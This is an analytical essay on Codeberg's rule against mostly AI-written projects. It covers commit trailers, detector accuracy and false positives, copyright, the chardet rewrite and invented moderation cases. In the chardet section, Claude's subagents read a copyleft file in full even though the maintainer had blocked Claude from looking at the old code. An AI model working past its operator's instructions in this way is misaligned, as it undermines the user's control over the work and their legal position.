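| An AI-generated avatar | AliasVault, a password manager | Nothing about who wrote it |

This is a far lower bar than "mostly". The list includes the operating system FreeBSD, in development since 1993, because it allows AI use and has two commits that credit Claude. Those commits would make no difference to a count of FreeBSD's code. The bar is even lower than SourceHut's, which allows programmers to have an LLM review their finished work.

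A low bar for inclusion suits the list's purpose, which is to help people avoid software with any connection to LLMs. Its maintainers do not present it as a list of projects that break Codeberg's terms, and they ask readers not to use it to harass developers. If somebody reports a project to Codeberg and cites its entry on the list, the moderator should judge the evidence behind the entry and give the listing itself no weight.

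Other volunteers have written programs that search for the same traces. AlternativeTo, a software directory, mentions several on Codeberg, including repo-slopscore, which checks a project's files and up to 5,000 of its commits for visible signs of AI use. Such a program could save a moderator an hour of reading, but it would miss any AI use that left no trace, and its score would not measure the share of the code that an agent wrote.

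### The incentive to hide AI use

Moderators who rely on disclosures will mostly catch people who were open about using AI. Imagine 100 mostly AI-written projects on Codeberg, of which 60 have commit trailers naming the agent. Moderators who search for trailers could remove those 60 but none of the other 40. New owners would notice that trailers had led to removals, and more of them would not disclose their AI use. Codeberg might then host as many AI-written projects as before but know less about them.

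Codeberg had already noticed people hiding their AI use when it announced the vote, but it did not estimate how many. The adoption studies can't provide an estimate either, because a commit without a trailer looks the same whether its author removed the trailer or the tool never added one. For the same reason, a moderator should not treat a missing trailer as a sign of dishonesty.

Losing these records would also hurt people who don't object to AI-written code. Tietze recommends having agents identify themselves so that teams can trace their work during review. The password manager KeePassXC allows AI-assisted contributions and encourages contributors to disclose them. The forum critic says a maintainer reviews every change, and thinks secure software should have exactly this policy. *Open Slopware* lists KeePassXC anyway, citing its announcement and pull requests made with Copilot.

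Codeberg could reduce the incentive to hide AI use by promising never to remove a project solely because it has a commit trailer or an instruction file. Codeberg would lose very little by this, because neither proves that a project is mostly AI-written. Moderators could also start with projects that cause trouble, and use these traces only to learn more about them. When moderators have discretion, as with small experiments, they could count openness about AI use in the owner's favour.

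None of this fully protects the owner whose 290 trailers show that Claude helped with nearly every commit. Codeberg would penalise an honest owner by removing that project, while someone who did the same work with Codex may have left no trailers. But sparing the project because its owner was open would allow what the clause prohibits.

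## Whether detectors can identify machine-written code

A project built with Codex may have no commit trailers or instruction files, so a moderator has only the code to judge by. Detectors are programs that estimate from the code whether a machine wrote it. The best ones are right about 99% of the time on the kinds of code in their training data, but many do no better than guessing on other kinds.

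### How detectors work

An LLM writes code one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. It calculates how likely every possible token is to come next and usually picks one of the likelier ones. Some detectors run a language model over finished code to measure how likely each token was, and they flag the code as machine-written if nearly all of the tokens were likely. After "for item in", for instance, a model may give "items" a high probability, so a person who types "leftovers" makes the code look more human.

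*Between Lines of Code* (2024) found that machine-written code is more concise and more predictable than human code, especially in its spaces and line breaks. Its detector, DetectCodeGPT, makes small changes to this spacing and measures how much less predictable the code becomes. Predictability tends to drop more for machine-written code, because the original was already close to what a model would generate.

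Other detectors are classifiers. Researchers train a neural network to distinguish human-written from machine-written code, using many thousands of samples whose origin they know. They often start with a network such as CodeBERT or UniXcoder, which has already learned general patterns from a lot of code. A classifier can pick up differences that nobody thought to look for, but it may also learn quirks of its training samples that don't help identify machine-written code elsewhere.

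A simpler kind of detector measures hand-picked features, such as the length of lines and names, the number of blank lines and how deeply blocks are nested. Nirob (2026), in *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, compared this approach with a classifier built on CodeBERT, using 600,000 samples. Both did extremely well, and the hand-picked features did slightly better. Another advantage of the simpler detector is that a moderator could tell an owner which features led to a flag.

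A watermark is a pattern that the generator adds on purpose. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves before each choice, and the LLM favours one half. Someone with the key can count how often the code uses the favoured half. Suppose an LLM has a real choice of token in 200 places. Unmarked code would use the favoured half about 100 times, while marked code might use it 150 times, a count that unmarked code would almost never reach by chance. But a short function may offer only 20 choices, because the programming language's grammar dictates the rest. Marked code might use the favoured half 15 times instead of 10, and about 2% of unmarked functions would reach 15 by chance.

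Watermarks need the vendor's cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to mark everything their coding agents write, and either give Codeberg the key or check code on its behalf. An owner who runs a model on their own computer could turn the watermark off, and renaming variables or rewriting lines would weaken it. A clear watermark would be much better evidence than coding style, but code without one could still be AI-generated.

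A record of authorship attached to each commit would be hard to forge if agents signed it cryptographically, as *Agent or Human?* suggests. But an owner could still copy the agent's code into a new commit without the record.

### Why code is harder than prose

Code can vary less between authors than prose does. Two programmers who sort a list of dates in Python may write exactly the same line, because the language has a standard way to do it. LLMs learned these standard ways from public code, so they write that line too.

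Many programmers also use a formatter, a program that rearranges code into a fixed layout. It removes the programmer's own spacing, which is one of the better clues to who wrote the code.

Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, note that detection methods based on predictability work less well on code than on prose because code's syntax is so regular. They also show two typical mistakes by their own classifier, which flagged a two-line function written by a person, apparently because it was so concise and had no comments, and passed a GPT-4 function whose chatty comments resembled a human tutorial.

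Detectors designed for prose can be very bad at judging code. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested the commercial detector GPTZero on a sample of its data. GPTZero classified only 53% of the human-written code as human, which implies a false positive rate of 47%. It detected only 10% of the machine-written code that the researchers had disguised as human, so it was more likely to flag human-written code than disguised LLM code.

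### Familiar and unfamiliar code

Researchers usually report an F1 score, which is 100% for a perfect detector and is high only if the detector catches most of the machine-written code and most of what it flags is machine-written. In most of these studies, they average the F1 scores for recognising human and machine code.

Orel, Azizov and Nakov (2025), in *CoDet-M4*, collected about 500,000 samples of Python, Java and C++ code, some written by people for GitHub projects and programming contests and the rest by five LLMs, including GPT-4o. The best classifier, based on UniXcoder, scored 98.7% on samples similar to its training data and 89.0% on four programming languages absent from that data. In a small test, it identified 87.3% of 126 samples from seven other LLMs or versions.

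It did much worse on short programs and fragments from other sources, where its F1 score was 55.0%. It labelled 72.8% of these samples correctly, but 69.1% of all the samples were machine-written, so a detector that flagged everything would have been almost as accurate.

For *Droid*, Orel and colleagues collected more than a million samples in seven languages from 43 LLMs, covering everyday software, programming puzzles and research code. A classifier trained on all three scored about 99% across the languages. A smaller version trained only on puzzles scored 98.3% on other puzzles but 49.6% on everyday software. A broad training set helps, but a moderator would need to know whether it included programs like the one under review.

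The researchers also ran the earlier CoDet-M4 classifier on the Droid data without retraining it, and it wrongly flagged 62% of the human-written code. After they retrained it on Droid, that rate fell to 4%. Its false positive rate therefore depended heavily on how closely its training data matched the code it had to judge.

Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *AICD Bench*, whose full collection has two million samples from 77 LLMs in nine programming languages. For the basic human-or-machine test, they trained detectors on programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on more languages and other kinds of software. All the trained detectors scored below the 45.7% achieved by random guessing, and the six neural networks scored between 25.5% and 34.1%.

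Detectors' scores fell more when the kind of software was new to them than when the programming language was. Scores averaged 63% when both were familiar, 42% when only the language was new and 20% when only the kind of software was new. Codeberg hosts software ranging from games to scientific tools, so a detector trained mainly on contest solutions would often have to judge kinds of software that were missing from its training data.

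SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, set a similar task in 2026. About 457,000 of its 500,000 training samples were in Python, while the test added five languages as well as research and production code (*FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026). The sixth-placed of 81 entries scored 73.7%, according to Ispas and Nisioi's *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026). *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that caught 87.9% of the machine-written code in the harder test, but 77.9% of what it flagged was human-written.

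| Detector | F1 on familiar code | F1 on unfamiliar code | What was unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orel and colleagues, CoDet-M4 | 98.7% | 55.0% | Sources and short fragments |
| Orel and colleagues, Droid, trained only on puzzles | 98.3% | 49.6% | Everyday software |
| Chauhan and Nur | 99.3% | 84.5% | Languages and kinds of software |
| Subhiksha G and colleagues | 99.4% | 35.3% | Languages and kinds of software |

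A detector's threshold can matter as much as its design. In *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) report that their classifier scored 48.0% with the usual threshold, slightly worse than random guessing. The same classifier scored 69.8% and came tenth when they flagged only the samples it rated as certainly machine-written. Choosing a good threshold for Codeberg would first require a set of Codeberg projects with known authorship.

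The benchmarks are also out of date for this purpose. None of the four includes a Claude model among its generators, and the newest OpenAI model in the largest collection is GPT-4o. *Droid* left out Claude 3.7 because of the cost. The clause names Claude and Codex, so a moderator who bought a detector based on these scores would need it to recognise models that were not in its training or test data.

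### Mixed and disguised code

Most benchmark samples have one author, but a project on Codeberg may combine an agent's work with its owner's. For *CoDet-M4*, Orel and colleagues imitated this by having LLMs fill gaps in human-written code or rewrite it. Their best ordinary classifier labelled about 65% of the mixed samples as machine-written, and it did worse as the share of human-written code increased. When they trained a new version to recognise mixed code as a separate category, it classified 86.2% of all samples correctly.

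Familiar data still made that version easier. In *AICD Bench*, the best classifier recognised only 39.1% of mixed samples and labelled 58.1% as entirely AI-written. Many of those samples were human programs that an LLM had rewritten. Their authorship is debatable, and a moderator who considers the LLM the author might accept some of the "entirely AI-written" labels.

Even a perfect detector of mixed code wouldn't show whether a project is mostly machine-written. *Droid* gives all its mixed samples the same label, though some kept as little as 10% of a person's lines and others as much as 85%. The clause would treat projects at those two levels differently, so Codeberg would need to estimate how much of the code is machine-written.

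Owners can also try to make an agent's code look human. *Droid* tested this by asking LLMs to write like a person and retraining some of them to prefer human-looking code. The predictability-based detector Fast-DetectGPT caught 48% of the resulting samples, and classifiers trained on similar disguised samples caught 92%. But a detector's developers have to anticipate each new disguise, and an owner can try several and publish the version that passes.

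### A test on real commits

*Agent or Human?* comes closer to a moderator's situation than the benchmarks do. Its dataset contains 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories, including about 141,000 by Claude Code and 27,000 by GitHub's Copilot agent. The researchers labeled the commits using commit trailers and agent accounts, then removed these signs before training their detectors. They tested the detectors on repositories not used in training.

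Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector would rank the agent's as more suspicious about 86% of the time. But agents made only 5.9% of the commits in the test. At the threshold the researchers chose, the detector caught about half of the agent commits, and two-thirds of the commits it flagged were labelled human.

Most of the difference was in the commit messages rather than the code. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, and a typical human one had 10. When the detector could see only the code, its score fell from 86% to 72%. When the researchers also compared Claude Code's commits only with human commits of similar size, it fell to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. An owner could remove the strongest clue by telling the agent to keep its messages short.

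Detectors also had trouble with agents missing from their training data. One trained on four other agents caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at its normal threshold. Its ranking was better than that figure suggests, at about 70%, but a moderator wouldn't know where to set a new threshold.

Detection also varied over time without any change to the detector. For Copilot, the ranking figure fell from 83% in July 2025 to 61% in May 2026, then rose to 78% in August. The researchers suggest a change in Copilot's workflow as one explanation, because fewer of its messages contained the standard line "Initial plan" during the dip. A host that scanned every month might conclude that Copilot use was falling when only the messages had changed.

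The real results may be somewhat better than these. The researchers labelled commits human if they had no known sign of AI, so some apparent false positives may have been correct. They plan to inspect some of these apparent false positives by hand. They excluded Codex because their labelling rules could not identify its commits.

General-purpose LLMs have become better at identifying machine-written code, but not good enough to replace disclosure. In *CoDet-M4*, GPT-4o classified only about 42% of samples correctly. In *Agent or Human?*, the much newer gpt-6-sol, given 16 examples, did about as well as some of the trained detectors. But if agent commits were as common in the test as they are in practice, only about one in seven of the commits it flagged would have been written by an agent.

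### Whether people can tell

*Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024) tested whether people could tell ChatGPT's code from human code. Participants were right about 50% of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve, even if they knew the programming language well. They attributed 41.1% of ChatGPT's code and 41.6% of the human code to ChatGPT.

Some participants relied on long variable names or strict naming conventions, and others thought ChatGPT's functions performed simpler operations. Careful programmers also choose descriptive names and write simple functions, though these may be real tendencies in ChatGPT's code. One participant admitted it was "basically hard to tell".

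The test is two years old and used an older model, so it doesn't show how well people would recognize code written by Claude Code today. A moderator can also look at a whole repository and talk to its owner. But someone who reports a project because a few functions "look like AI" may have little more evidence than the test's participants had.

*Agent or Human?* describes a case in which the maintainer of a free media player closed a contribution that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, calling it likely AI-generated. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor replied that AI tools had only supplied autocompletion, and the commits had no agent signature. The size of the change made the suspicion reasonable, but the endorsements added no evidence about how the contributor had written the code.

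### Estimating a share across millions of functions

Detectors are more useful for measuring how common AI-written code is. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier on Python functions written by people and by three OpenAI models. To get closely matched pairs, they had one LLM describe each human function in English and another write a new function from the description. They then applied the classifier to 31 million functions from GitHub and estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of new or heavily changed Python functions by US contributors at the end of 2024, compared with 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China.

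They did not simply count the flags. If researchers know how often a detector is wrong, they can correct the total:

AI-written share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (share of AI-written code caught − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written functions and 5% of human-written ones. If it flags 13.5% of a large collection, the estimated AI-written share is (13.5 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 10%. We can estimate this share without knowing which functions were AI-written.

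The correction works only if the error rates are right for the new code. If the false positive rate on GitHub is really 10%, the detector flags 18% of a collection that is 10% AI-written, and the formula gives 15.3%. Daniotti and colleagues partly guard against this by running checks on years before AI coding tools existed, when any flag must be a mistake. Codeberg could do the same with its older code. It could then use a random sample to estimate how much AI-written code it hosts, without accusing anyone. This would take far fewer resources than the full scan it has decided not to invest in.

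The formula is unreliable for a single repository, even one with many functions, because the 5% false positive rate is an average over many programmers. Suppose someone has written 400 functions by hand. At the average rate, the detector would flag about 20 of them, and the corrected AI share would be close to zero. But if this person writes tidy, heavily commented code that the detector flags 60% of the time, it will flag about 240. The formula would then put the AI share at 65%, and the owner would appear to have broken the clause.

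Unusual programmers like this one matter less in a study of 200,000 people, because most of the others write differently. But within one repository, the same habits may appear in every function, so checking more functions doesn't help. A second detector may not help either. In *AICD Bench*, Orel and colleagues found some human-written samples that every detector flagged, but no machine-written samples that every detector missed. They found nothing typical of an LLM in the human samples, which were just unlike the human examples in the training data.

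### How many flags would be wrong

Suppose Codeberg scanned 10,000 repositories, of which 1,000 are mostly machine-written. Assume for illustration that the detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,000. It would flag 900 mostly machine-written repositories and 450 others, so a third of the 1,350 flagged repositories would not have broken the clause.

If only 200 of the 10,000 repositories were mostly machine-written, the detector would flag 180 of them and 490 others, so 73% of the flags would be wrong. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but a larger share of its flags are wrong because fewer repositories are machine-written and more are human-written.

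The table below repeats the calculation with published rates. The 92% for Droid's larger classifier is its result on disguised code, and it would probably catch a larger share of ordinary machine-written code. The false positive rate for *Agent or Human?* is calculated from the paper's other published figures.

| Rates from | Machine-written code caught | False positive rate | Wrong flags if 10% is machine-written | Wrong flags if 2% is machine-written |
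|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 90% | 5% | 450 of 1,350 (33%) | 490 of 670 (73%) |
| Orel and colleagues, Droid, familiar code | 92% | 2% | 180 of 1,100 (16%) | 196 of 380 (52%) |
| *Agent or Human?*, real commits | 50% | 6.3% | 566 of 1,063 (53%) | 616 of 715 (86%) |
| Chauhan and Nur, unfamiliar code | 93.8% | 24% | 2,160 of 3,098 (70%) | 2,352 of 2,540 (93%) |

These rates are for pieces of code or single commits. None of the studies measured how often detectors misjudge whether a whole repository is mostly machine-written, so the table gives only a rough idea of what Codeberg could expect.

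Raising the threshold should reduce false positives, though it also misses more machine-written code, but it doesn't always reduce them enough. *Agent or Human?* looked at the 1% of commits that one of its detectors rated most suspicious. Of these, 68% were still labelled human, and the group included only about 5% of the agents' commits.

If 10% of projects were mostly machine-written, a scan of 300,000 repositories at the illustrative rates would produce 40,500 flags. Checking them by hand at half an hour each would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

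The share of flags that are wrong falls as AI-written projects become more common. If half of the 10,000 repositories were mostly machine-written, the illustrative detector would flag 4,750, and only 250 of those flags (5%) would be wrong. This could matter soon for new projects, since many of those on GitHub already show signs of agents. But each human-written project would still have a one-in-twenty chance of being falsely flagged.

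A moderator could also run a detector only on projects that somebody has reported. If half of those projects break the clause, a flag would be correct 95% of the time with the illustrative rates and 80% with Chauhan and Nur's. These figures hold only if the report and the flag are independent evidence. The flag adds very little if the detector responded to the same long comments and tidy layout that led a user to report the project.

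Chauhan and Nur consider human review essential before anyone uses their detector to make an important decision. To correct the detector's mistakes, a moderator would need evidence besides the code, such as early drafts or the owner's account of how they wrote it.

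## Whether Codeberg's reasons support a test of authorship

Finding out who wrote a project's code takes a lot of work and often fails. It might still be worthwhile if authorship determined which projects cause the problems Codeberg wants to prevent. The clause mentions unclear copyright and weak safeguards against harmful code, and Codeberg's post of 23 July adds the cost of hosting. The post's argument about collaboration depends more on who maintains a project than on who wrote it.

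### Who owns AI-written code

Codeberg requires public projects to have a free licence. A licence is permission from the copyright owner, so someone who has no copyright in a program has nothing to license. Whether the program copies other people's code is a separate question. A program that nobody owns may contain no copied code, while an author may own a program that includes a function copied without permission.

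U.S. copyright protects AI output only where a person determined enough of its expression, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). Writing prompts is not enough, but creatively arranging or modifying the output can be. Authors don't lose their copyright by using AI as an aid or by including AI-generated material in a larger human work. The conclusion about prompts could change, because it is based on "current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025).

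Codeberg is in Berlin, so German law matters at least as much. The Federal Ministry of Justice's *Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1965) protects only an author's "own intellectual creations". It applies the same standard to computer programs, whatever their quality, but does not protect the ideas behind them.

In *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), the Munich local court (AG München) applied the German standard to three AI-generated logos. The person who had prompted the AI sued an acquaintance for copying them, and lost. One prompt was 1,700 characters long, but the court compared it to a written commission for a designer because it left the creative decisions to the AI. The court gave no weight to the time and care spent on prompts or to the choice of one logo out of four. Claimants must prove that their own creative choices dominate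 the output enough to make the whole their original creation.

The court used "dominate" to describe creative influence, which is different from "mostly" as measured by a line count. An owner who specified the structure of every function might hold the copyright in code that an agent typed in full. For Extractor, the tool that Claude wrote entirely, a court would look at what the 678 instructions specified, and their number alone would not earn their author a copyright. But this was a local court's decision about pictures, and other courts may treat code differently.

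A majority share also matters little to copyright when a person and an agent wrote different parts. In the household budgeting program from the discussion of measurement, the agent drafted 7,000 of the 11,000 surviving lines and the owner wrote 4,000. If the agent added another 20,000 lines, the owner's share would fall from 36% to 13%, but the owner would keep any copyright in the original 4,000. If the agent's share instead fell to 40%, that change would not give the owner copyright in the agent's lines.

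Doubtful ownership harms projects with a copyleft licence most, because that licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms. If a company put the agent's unedited lines into a closed product, the budgeting program's owner might have no right to object. Under a permissive licence, the owner would already have allowed such use.

The ownership concern is strongest for a project like Extractor, where no person wrote any code and there may be no copyright holder. It is therefore a better reason for setting the threshold near 100% than for setting it at half. When owners are unsure of their rights, Codeberg could also address the concern by asking them to use a licence equivalent to the public domain. Users could then do as they liked with the code whether or not anyone owned it.

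### Whether the code copies someone else's

AI tools sometimes reproduce code from their training data. In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), programmers complained that Copilot and Codex could do this without including the author's name and licence terms, and gave nearly verbatim examples. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, calls the decision the first major appellate ruling on how AI coding tools can use open source code.

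The programmers lost on 16 September. They had relied on a law against removing or altering copyright information, and the court held that the tools create new works that never contained this information. The programmers had no claim for ordinary copyright infringement before the court, so it did not decide whether nearly verbatim output infringes. It also declined to consider their argument about how the tools take in code, because they had forfeited it. But it accepted that they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, so Codeberg's worry about copying is reasonable.

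But this risk depends on how much AI-written code a project contains and how closely that code resembles other code, and the AI-written share is a poor guide to either. If one in every 1,000 AI-written functions copies somebody's work, a program with 2,000 functions, 900 of them written by an agent, would contain 0.9 copied functions on average. A tool with 40 functions, all written by an agent, would contain 0.04. The clause allows the program and bars the tool, although the program would contain over twenty times as many copied functions on average.

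The Apache Software Foundation's *Checking a Generative AI Tool's Terms of Use (Draft)* addresses another licensing risk by having contributors check whether the AI vendor's terms restrict what others may do with the generated code. This check doesn't depend on how much of a project is AI-generated, because even a single function with such a restriction would be a problem in free software. The terms may differ between the free and paid versions of a tool, and a vendor might allow only non-commercial use of output from the free one. The draft is not yet official guidance, and Apache can question contributors more easily than Codeberg can question everyone it hosts. But Codeberg's users already have to make sure their projects have a suitable licence, and they could check an AI vendor's terms at the same time.

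### The chardet rewrite

Codeberg also objects to "license laundering", in which someone has an LLM regenerate copyleft code from its training data and publishes the result without the copyleft terms. SourceHut makes a similar complaint and gives the chardet library as its example.

chardet is a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence. Dan Blanchard, its maintainer since 2012, had long wanted to change the licence, which had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. In 2026 he rewrote it with Claude in five days. He published the result in March as version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence.

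Pilgrim replied that the maintainers had no right to do this. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes his argument that they knew the original code too well for the rewrite to count as a clean-room implementation, and that a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights. In a clean room, one team studies the old program and writes a specification, and a second team builds the new program without seeing the old code.

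Blanchard concedes that he only approximated a clean room. He started with an empty repository and told Claude not to use LGPL code, but Claude had learned about chardet in training and could describe its internals from memory, with some mistakes. Claude also read several old files during the work, some at Blanchard's request. The most serious case was a 567-line file that Claude's subagents (helpers it starts for part of a task) read in full without his asking. Blanchard points out that he had committed the new detection code two days earlier, and that 510 of the old file's lines were his own.

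His main defence is that the new code is different. He compared the versions with JPlag, a plagiarism checker that ignores variable names, and found an average similarity of 0.04% between versions 6 and 7. The average alone is weak evidence, because it was only 3.3% between versions 5.2 and 6, even though the detection code had carried over unchanged. JPlag's maximum similarity is more informative, at 80% for that earlier pair and 1.3% for versions 6 and 7.

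Corbet doubts that similarity scores can show whether the new chardet derives from the old, because an LLM can easily rewrite code in another style. A translation of chardet into Lisp, another programming language, would also score low, but most people would say it derived from the original. Blanchard's better answer is that the structure also changed, whereas a translation into Lisp would have kept the old structure. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side, each with its own running score, and the new one passes the text through twelve stages in turn.

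Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring chardet 7 to stay under the LGPL. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified protected material from earlier versions in it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Blanchard therefore seems to have the stronger legal case, although he knew of no court ruling on AI-assisted rewrites. He later switched to 0BSD, a public-domain-equivalent licence, to avoid the question of whether anyone can own AI-generated code. chardet's changelog now lists version 7.0.0 as 0BSD.

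SourceHut could still object that such rewrites harm free software even if they are legal. Blanchard partly agrees. Programmers have reimplemented other people's software for decades, and the free software movement itself began by reimplementing Unix, but he accepts that AI has made it far easier to escape a copyleft licence.

The clause is badly suited to preventing this. It would bar chardet 7 from Codeberg because Claude wrote nearly all of it, but it would do so even if Pilgrim had agreed to the rewrite or Blanchard had kept the LGPL. The clause would also allow a text editor with 12,000 hand-written lines that included chardet 7's roughly 4,000 lines, because AI-written code would make up only a quarter of the total. The informal guidelines might well protect chardet itself, because it has many years of history from before LLMs.

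Codeberg could instead prohibit owners from replacing a copyleft project with a rewrite under a more permissive licence unless the earlier authors agree. Moderators could usually check this from the project's name, licences and release notes. The rule would also cover rewrites by hand, and it would be stricter than copyright law if Blanchard is right. People could still publish an independent program under a new name. Corbet thinks that doing so would have drawn much less attention in chardet's case.

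### Harmful code and human review

Codeberg has said little about its second reason. The clause refers to another paragraph of the terms for harmful code, and the July post does not discuss it. Borisov takes the phrase to include malicious code. Authorship hardly matters for malicious code, because Codeberg would want to remove a program that steals passwords whether a person or an agent wrote it.

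Accidental security flaws are a better argument for the clause, but neither Codeberg nor SourceHut gives figures for how often AI-written code contains them. Even if AI-written code has more flaws, that alone would not justify ignoring review. Suppose an agent leaves four serious flaws in a 10,000-line program and a person leaves two in a program of the same length. If careful review and testing remove three-quarters of the flaws, the agent's program has one left after review, while the person's unreviewed program still has two, so the clause would bar the safer program. If review removes only a quarter, the agent's program has three left, and Codeberg has a better reason to ask who wrote it.

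Review can miss problems even when an experienced maintainer is paying attention. On the first day of the chardet rewrite, Blanchard blocked Claude's attempts to look at the old code, but its subagents still read the 567-line file two days later. Claude's work in that session, meant to keep the new version compatible with the old one, had bugs that took weeks to fix, though they were not security flaws. An owner who never reads the code will probably catch fewer problems.

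But LLMs also find real security bugs, as SourceHut acknowledges, so a project whose owner has an LLM check every release might be safer than one whose owner avoids LLMs.

Codeberg's best argument here is that people can publish AI-generated code faster than anyone can review it. The developer in the adoption study who published at least 2,500 lines a day would have needed more than twelve hours a day to review them at 200 lines an hour, so probably nobody read most of that code carefully. But someone else might use Claude to write a 3,000-line tool over six months and have plenty of time to read all of it. The concern about harmful code therefore supports a requirement that owners understand and test what they publish, as Debian asks of its contributors. It also supports Codeberg's guideline against projects that agents create autonomously. Codeberg would struggle to verify that owners had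 reviewed their code, but a test of authorship has the same problem.

### What a ban would save

A type of drive that Codeberg bought for €700 some years ago now costs €3,700 and is often out of stock. Codeberg blames the training and use of LLMs for driving up the price of storage and memory. Removing AI-written projects could reduce the number of drives Codeberg needs, but it would not make them cheaper.

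Suppose Codeberg needs ten new drives, and mostly AI-generated projects would take up a fifth of their space. Removing all those projects would cut the bill from €37,000 to €29,600. Ten drives would have cost €7,000 at the old price, so most of the increase would remain.

The ban would do even less about crawlers. According to Codeberg, AI companies' crawlers try to read every page on the site, including old versions of files that never changed. This causes resource-intensive database queries and takes administrators' time, and some of the defences hinder legitimate users. The crawlers collect training data regardless of who wrote the code. Removing a project with thousands of commits would leave them fewer pages to read, but an old hand-written project may have just as many. One commenter on Hacker News suggested that the ban might make Codeberg more useful to AI companies, as a source of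 training data with little AI-written code in it.

Codeberg's complaint about "ghost projects" is more relevant. Codeberg says that some projects with one developer and virtually no users consume at least as much as some of its largest community projects. If agents wrote most of these projects, a ban could save a useful amount of storage and machine time.

Codeberg does not appear to have said how many such AI-generated projects it hosts, what share of storage or CI/CD they use, or how it knows that AI wrote them. A member asked about this at the assembly and got an answer about crawlers. The pattern is probably real, since SourceHut describes it too, but SourceHut gives no figures either, so its size is unknown.

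Even if AI-written projects used half of Codeberg's capacity, that would not show that Codeberg needs to ask about authorship, because a resource quota like those Ronacher and others have suggested would restrict the same projects directly. The authorship clause would save more capacity than a quota only by excluding AI-written projects small enough to fit within the quota, and Codeberg intends to tolerate many of those anyway.

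Codeberg could object that owners would get around a quota by opening several accounts. But owners can also get around the clause by removing commit trailers.

The post also mentions harms outside Codeberg, such as air pollution and the use of electricity and drinking water. It reports that data centres already consume 40% of Frankfurt's electricity. These are reasons to use less AI, but an owner who moves to GitHub because of the clause can keep using Claude as much as before. A large project that is 40% AI-written may have used far more electricity than a script that is entirely AI-written. SourceHut's total ban fits this concern better, since SourceHut at least asks every user to stop generating code.

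### Authorship as a shortcut

Codeberg could answer that it treats authorship as a sign of likely harm, not as proof of harm in each case. A project that an agent mostly wrote is more likely than others to have doubtful ownership, little review and wasteful tests, and volunteers can't investigate all of this for every repository. Speed limits rest on similar reasoning, since they apply to careful drivers too.

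A shortcut should be easier to check than the problem it stands for, though. Police can measure a car's speed in a second, but a moderator may spend hours on a repository without learning who wrote most of it. Some of the problems are easier to check directly, since Codeberg's servers already record storage and test time, and someone who complains about copied code can usually point to the original. Ownership can't be settled without asking who created what, but that question is about individual parts of a program rather than the majority of its lines.

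A simpler defence would be that Codeberg's members want their donations to support software that people write. Authorship would then matter for its own sake, and Codeberg wouldn't have to show that AI-generated software is worse. The word "mostly" would be a compromise that keeps the focus on human work without turning away maintainers who accept some AI-written patches.

Moderators would need to know which justification Codeberg relies on. For example, Claude Code might write an entire 20 MB program, whose owner then studies and tests every line, finds no copied code and releases it under 0BSD. Codeberg's worries about copyright, harmful code and cost would give moderators very little reason to remove the program, but a preference for human-written software would give them one.

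## How projects built with Claude Code or Codex would be decided

Codeberg said in July that its moderators would work out how to apply the clause as cases arose. It does not appear to have published any decisions since, so the six projects below and all their figures are invented.

| Invented project | How it came about | Clause | Informal guidelines | Do the texts disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
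| Podcast player | Claude Code wrote 28,000 of its 30,000 lines for one owner, who tests it heavily on Codeberg's machines | Bars it | Probably unwelcome | No |
| Receipt script | Codex wrote all 150 lines | Bars it | Probably tolerated | Yes |
| Calendar library | Two people wrote it by hand from 2016 and now maintain it mainly with Codex | Depends on the count | Probably unaffected | Perhaps |
| Map viewer | One person wrote most of it by hand and accepted some agent-written patches | Allows it | Probably unaffected | No |
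| Cost tracker | Claude Code wrote nearly all of this tool, which adds up what Claude Code sessions cost | Bars it | Probably unwelcome | Probably not |
| Backup program | Claude Code drafted 9,500 of its 10,000 lines, and an experienced developer reviewed them all | Bars it | Unclear | Perhaps |

### The podcast player and the receipt script

The podcast player took its owner four months to build. It runs tests on 14 platforms every night, stores 6 GiB of release files and has about five users. Of its 400 commits, 380 have a trailer naming Claude. It clearly breaks the clause. It also involves heavy use of LLMs and far more resource use than one person coding by hand could have caused, both of which the guidelines list as examples of what is unwelcome. The trailers and the owner's account of who wrote what would be enough to settle the case.

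A moderator could also decide the case on resource use, without judging authorship. Codeberg asks owners to request permission before they use more than 1.5 GiB for packages, attachments and other large files, and it expects them to try to reduce their use first. Owners cannot pay for extra resources. If the owner moved the tests to their own computer and deleted the old releases, only a side project of a few megabytes would remain. Moderators might tolerate that, although the clause would still bar it.

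The receipt script renames scanned receipts by date. The clause has no minimum size, so it bars the script, but Codeberg expects to tolerate tools that use few resources and are unlikely to attract a community anyway. The script's 150 lines give a moderator very little to examine, so only the owner could say for certain that Codex wrote it, and a moderator who intends to tolerate the script has no reason to ask.

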